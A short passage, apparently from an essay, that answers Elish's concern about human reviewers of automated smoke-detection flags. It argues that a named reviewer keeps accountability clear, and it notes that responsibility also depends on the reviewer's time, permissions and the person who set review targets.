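The reply to Elish is that a named person keeps accountability clear. A person who decides whether smoke is a fire can explain the decision, learn from it and answer questions under oath. If software dismissed the flag, the developer could blame the camera's settings, the vendor could blame the developer and the agency could blame the vendor. Juries also have long experience of judging whether a person took reasonable care, but much less of judging whether a software threshold of 0.4 was reasonable.

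This reply is persuasive only if the named person could realistically have decided otherwise. An analyst who had time to check a second camera and permission to keep watching can fairly be held responsible for a dismissal. If the analyst had only 20 seconds per flag and a supervisor who complained about false alerts, they bear little responsibility, and the record should also name the person who set the 20-second target.
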